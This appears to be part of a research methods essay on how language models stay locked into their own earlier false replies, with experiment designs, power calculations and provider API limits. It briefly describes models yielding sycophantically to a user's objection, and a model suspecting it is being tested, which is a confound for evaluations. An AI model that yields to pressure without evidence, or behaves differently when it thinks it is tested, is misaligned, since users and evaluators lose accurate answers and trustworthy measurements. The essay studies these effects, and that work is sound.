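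*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full design, using video as the evidence. The models could see 24 frames of a video throughout a conversation, received one clue per turn about an object or moment in it, and replied to each one. Deleting the earlier replies before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in the six models tested. Replacing them with a consistent wrong answer lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 28.9 points. Deletion also changes the positions of the remaining text, but a method that preserved those positions gave similar gains.

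These models made their early guesses before they had all the clues, so their errors came largely from missing information and not from a false prior. A design needs one condition that replaces the earlier replies with a neutral one and another that removes them, because a model may copy the neutral reply. In this study, replacing the earlier replies with "Noted." raised accuracy in four of the six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B gave "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of 3,218 questions, and its accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9%.

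### Estimating a, e and k

Logistic regression estimates how much each factor adds to the log-odds of an answer, so it can recover the quantities in the opening illustration. With the neutral reply as the baseline, the equation is

L = aᵢ − eE + kF − tT + hH + uM + mEF

L is the log-odds of the false answer over the true one, and aᵢ is the model's prior for fact i. E is 1 if the prompt contains the relevant passage and 0 if it contains the control passage. F, T, H and M are 1 if the earlier reply is false, true, hedged or missing, respectively. The last term allows a false reply to weaken the effect of the evidence as well as add support for the falsehood. This may have happened when Gemini 3 called Karpathy's articles forgeries.

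Invented results for one fact show how this works. Each cell gives the share of false answers.

| Earlier reply | Control passage | Passage naming Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88% | 27% |
| False | 97% | 82% |

In log-odds, the top row is 2 and −1, so a is 2 and e is 3. The false reply with the control passage gives 3.5, so k is 1.5. If the two influences only added up, the last cell would be 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, or 62%. The observed 82% corresponds to 1.5, so m is 1. The model's own statement therefore also cut the weight of the passage from 3 to 2.

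If a language model always gives the false answer on some fact, the prior for that fact has no finite estimate. A mixed-effects model avoids this problem by treating the priors as draws from a common distribution. Answers that are neither true nor false need a separate count, because otherwise a reply that only confuses the language model could look like one that moves it from one answer to the other.

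The three views predict different patterns:

| Comparison | First view | Second view | Third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in a fresh conversation | Model usually accepts it | Model often keeps the falsehood | Model usually accepts it |
| Passage after the model's own false reply | Accepts it much less often | Same as in a fresh conversation | Nearly the same as in a fresh conversation |
| Passage after the same sentence from another writer | Smaller effect than its own reply | No effect | Little effect |
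| Passage after a true reply | Falsehood becomes much rarer | No change | Falsehood becomes slightly rarer |
| Bare objection to a correct answer | Model usually keeps the answer | Keeps it if the prior is strong | Model often gives it up |

The last row requires a separate set of facts that the model knows. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes expressing disagreement from supplying evidence, and *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the disagreement from the answer that the user proposes. Together, these distinctions give three kinds of objection: "That's wrong", "That's wrong, it's Marsh", and the report of the appointment. A model that responds equally to all three is yielding to the user rather than weighing evidence.

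The results could also support different views for different facts, depending on the strength of the prior.

### How many trials

A small experiment can easily miss an effect or produce one by chance. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each condition then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

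independent trials. For 60% and 50%, the formula gives 385, and a common variant gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. Ten conditions would need 3,900 answers from each model. Telling 70% from 50% takes only about 90 trials per condition, while telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560.

The number of trials needed also depends on the starting rate. With k = 1.5, a false reply that raises the rate from 27% to 62% can be detected with fewer than 30 trials per condition. If the rate starts at 88%, the same k raises it only to 97%, and detecting this takes about 130. Detecting a weak loop with k = 0.3 would take about 830, even starting from 27%. Researchers should therefore include some facts on which the passage brings the model close to even odds, since the effect would be hard to detect using only falsehoods the model already strongly favours.

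Testing whether the false reply weakens the evidence (the term m) takes more trials because it requires comparing two differences. When the probabilities are near 50%, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between those differences takes about 780 trials per condition.

Answers about the same fact tend to agree, so ten answers about each of 39 facts provide less information than 390 independent trials. Using every fact in every condition removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but the effect of the earlier reply can still vary between facts. Suresh and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole videos 4,000 times and recalculating their results each time. The same method works with facts, and adding facts usually helps more than adding answers per fact.

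### Other explanations for a positive result

The control passage and the neutral reply keep the number of turns equal, but a long defence of Brandt puts more text between the question and the final answer. If the researcher tests long replies, the neutral reply should be equally long and discuss something else about the museum.

The model may have good reason to reject a passage. To account for this, the researcher can have the model rate each passage's plausibility in a fresh conversation, then check whether the effect of the false reply remains among passages with similar ratings. It also helps to include some false passages about facts that the model otherwise states correctly. A model that accepts these as readily as the true ones isn't good at recovering from error, even if it abandons every falsehood in the main test.

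A model may also repeat an earlier answer simply by copying it. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials but its original answer in only 8.8%, so its responses still depended on the question. A lock-in test needs a similar check on easy questions, because on harder ones a repeated answer could be either copied or believed.

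The model may also suspect that it is in a test, as Gemini 3 did during a casual coding task. Using genuine articles and ordinary requests reduces this risk. A separate copy of the model can read the conversations from each condition and estimate how likely each is to be a test. If the estimates are higher after the false reply, suspicion could explain part of the apparent effect. Discarding every conversation in which the model mentions a test would be a mistake, because the remaining ones might differ between conditions.

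### Measurements for open-weight models

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can read the log-odds of "Brandt" and "Marsh" directly instead of estimating them from hundreds of answers. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) used this approach with multiple-choice questions, comparing the probability of a wrong option after a misleading conversation with its probability in a clean one. Shnaidman calls the difference the hysteresis gap. The method is sensitive and takes little compute, but the probability of an option's letter may differ from what the model would write in a full answer.

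The same access makes it possible to follow the influence of the evidence as an answer grows. The researcher stops the answer after 0, 50, 100 and 200 tokens, adds the words "So the director is", and calculates

e(t) = L(control passage, t) − L(relevant passage, t)

where t is the number of tokens so far. The text of the answer must be identical in both terms, or the difference will include the effect of different wording. A second series uses neutral text of the same length. If e starts at 3 and falls to 2.9 after 200 neutral tokens but to 1.8 after 200 tokens defending Brandt, then length accounts for 0.1 of the loss and the content of the answer for another 1.1. (These figures are invented.)

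Suresh and colleagues measured something similar without using probabilities. They greyed out either the video frames that showed the relevant events or an equal number of other frames, and compared the loss of accuracy. When all the clues came in one message, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy across seven models by 15.0 points more than greying out the others. In a conversation, the difference was only 5.7 points, and deleting the models' earlier replies raised it to 13.7. So the replies made the models less dependent on the relevant frames. This may not always be harmful, because a reply can describe a frame accurately and make the frame itself less necessary.

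Token entropy, measured at every position, shows where the model settles on a name. Entropy also rises at sentence boundaries, rare words and changes of topic, so the researcher should compare answers with the same sentence structure. To measure semantic entropy, the researcher samples many answers at three points: before the model has generated any text, after its false statement, and after the passage. Low semantic entropy at the last point could mean that the answers agree on either Brandt or Marsh, so the researcher must record which name they give.

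### Phan's most feasible predictions

Phan considers the effect of a forced hedge one of the easiest predictions to test. The researcher makes the model begin its answer with "I am uncertain about this, but…" and lets it continue. If confident text drives the loop, the hedge should keep token entropy higher afterwards and lead the model to fabricate less. The prediction fails if entropy collapses anyway or if the model fabricates just as much.

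Phan acknowledges a confound: the hedge changes the style of the whole answer. A positive result would show that a hesitant opening leads to a different answer, but not that individual words interrupt a loop. Three more openings would help narrow this down: a confident one ("I am certain about this:"), a neutral one ("Here is the answer:"), and one that expresses doubt about something irrelevant ("I am uncertain how to spell this, but…"). If the irrelevant doubt works as well as the relevant one, style is the better explanation.

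The hedge might also reduce inventions only by making the model decline to answer, so the researcher should count refusals and correct answers separately. To connect the test with lock-in, the researcher can then show the model the contradicting passage. The factorial design does this with its hedged reply. If h is much smaller than k, a hedged falsehood is easier to correct than a confident one.

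Tsui tested a related intervention after the error instead of before it. Adding "Wait" to a model's wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The word may prompt a model to reconsider correct answers too, so a lock-in test should also add it after those.

Phan also predicts that inventions are most common on questions the model can almost answer. To test this, a researcher can group questions by how often the model answers them correctly, then compare how common inventions are in each group. The prediction fails if inventions keep becoming more common as uncertainty rises. Phan cites a 2025 study by another team led by Zhang, in which models that scored above roughly 65% on a set of graduate-level questions resisted a user's false claims reasonably well, while weaker models mostly gave in. However, that study compares different models, and the prediction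 is about questions of different difficulty for one model.

Even a peak in the middle could be misleading, because the same change in log-odds shifts a probability most when that probability is near 50%. The researcher should therefore compare the groups in log-odds.

Phan also expects a model's honest uncertainty to fade over a long answer. To test this, a researcher can have the model begin with a qualified statement, then pause it at intervals and ask for the probability that the statement is true. The prediction fails if these estimates stay as accurate as they were at the start. A lack of further hedges in the text would be weak evidence of fading, since writers seldom repeat a qualification in every paragraph.

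Phan's fourth accessible prediction is that reasoning will make models more confident without making their confidence more accurate. Researchers can test this on models that allow a limit on the length of reasoning, but they have to assign the limits at random. If the model sets the length, it may reason longest on the hardest questions, which would mix the effects of length and difficulty.

### Base models, reasoning and text diffusion

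A researcher can find out whether post-training makes errors harder to recover from by running the same test on a base model and its post-trained version. Both models should receive the conversation as a plain transcript, because a base model has no built-in roles for user and assistant. The researcher should also estimate the prior separately for each model, because post-training can change it. The Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues used suit this test because they include several post-trained versions of the same base model.

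The model can use extended reasoning at two points in the test, before the first answer and after the passage. Switching it on and off separately at each point would show where it helps and where it does harm. In open-weight models, the researcher can also replace the false name in the reasoning while leaving the final answer unchanged, to test whether the reasoning sustains an error that the user never sees.

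Another way to test for lock-in is to compare against text-diffusion models, which start with a block of blank or random tokens and fill it in over several passes, so later words can influence earlier ones. Some can also replace words they have already chosen, though many designs can't. If errors persist because earlier words are fixed, models that can revise their words should correct more errors than models that can't.

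Nobody seems to have tested lock-in this way yet. A good test would use a single diffusion model, start it with a false sentence and a passage that contradicts it, and allow revision in only half of the trials. Results from comparing a diffusion model with an autoregressive one would be hard to interpret, because the two would also differ in size, training data and priors. Even the single-model result would apply only within one answer, because a diffusion model also receives its earlier answers in the conversation as fixed input.

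### What the providers allow

The two-conversation test works on any chatbot. The other experiments depend on what the provider allows, and in late 2026 the leading commercial models had more restrictions than many older ones.

Planting a complete earlier reply is the easiest part, because Anthropic's API accepts a list of user and assistant messages. That is enough for the factorial design. The forced hedge requires a prefilled answer, in which the researcher writes the opening and the model continues from it. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error when a request includes a prefilled answer. Tsui also found that most closed models don't support prefilling.

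Editing replies is more complicated with newer Claude models, which return encrypted records of their reasoning for developers to send back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company now checks whether the text before such a record has changed, to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models. An edited conversation produces an error unless the developer drops the records. A researcher who edits replies in some conditions should therefore drop the records in all of them, or the conditions will also differ in whether the model can see its earlier reasoning.

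Comparing answers with and without reasoning is also becoming harder. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model no longer lets users switch reasoning off, which Opus 5 still does at most settings. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Of the data these tests use, token probabilities are the hardest to get. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra does not return them or accept a custom temperature. A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, indicates that GPT-5.1 returned them for plain text with reasoning switched off. For Google's models, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced in July 2025 that token probabilities were available for Gemini on Vertex AI. Later, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that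 requests for them had begun to fail on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

If a provider withholds probabilities, researchers can estimate how likely a model is to give a particular answer by sampling repeatedly. With 100 samples, the estimate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But sampling isn't a practical way to estimate the entropy at every token, so tests of Phan's central prediction have to use open-weight models.

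### Checks for deployers

A company that uses a language model can keep a list of about 50 facts from its own field that have changed since the model's training, such as prices, regulations and product versions. It can then run the two-conversation test on each fact whenever it changes the model or its instructions. With 50 trials per condition, the test will reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, so it is useful mainly for finding large problems. Even if the model accepts the passage in all 50 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

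The same comparison can help diagnose errors in use. When a document or search result contradicts the model's answer and the model doesn't change it, the software can send the question and the new evidence to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy usually gets the answer right, the earlier conversation is the likely cause, and the deployer should restart from a clean history. If it makes the same mistake, a restart won't help, and the deployer needs clearer evidence or firmer instructions about which source to trust. For doubts about the date, OpenAI added an experimental setting to its Agents API in October 2026 that periodically gives the model the current time.

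Removing an error from the conversation is more reliable than asking the model to ignore it. Shnaidman had a simulated user press a wrong answer on seven open-weight models with two sets of questions, making 14 combinations of model and question set. Telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure, retracting the claim or asking the model to verify its answer restored its normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14. Deleting the misleading conversation restored it in all 14. The deleted text included both the user's claims and the model's replies, so the result doesn't show which of them had changed the model's behaviour.

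Evidence also worked when the misleading conversation stayed in place. Adding a trusted statement based on the correct answers raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9% and cut the share of answers that followed the user's error from 41.2% to 4.3%. Few real documents address a question so directly, but a deployer who can't delete the history should at least add a source to the correction instead of just repeating it.
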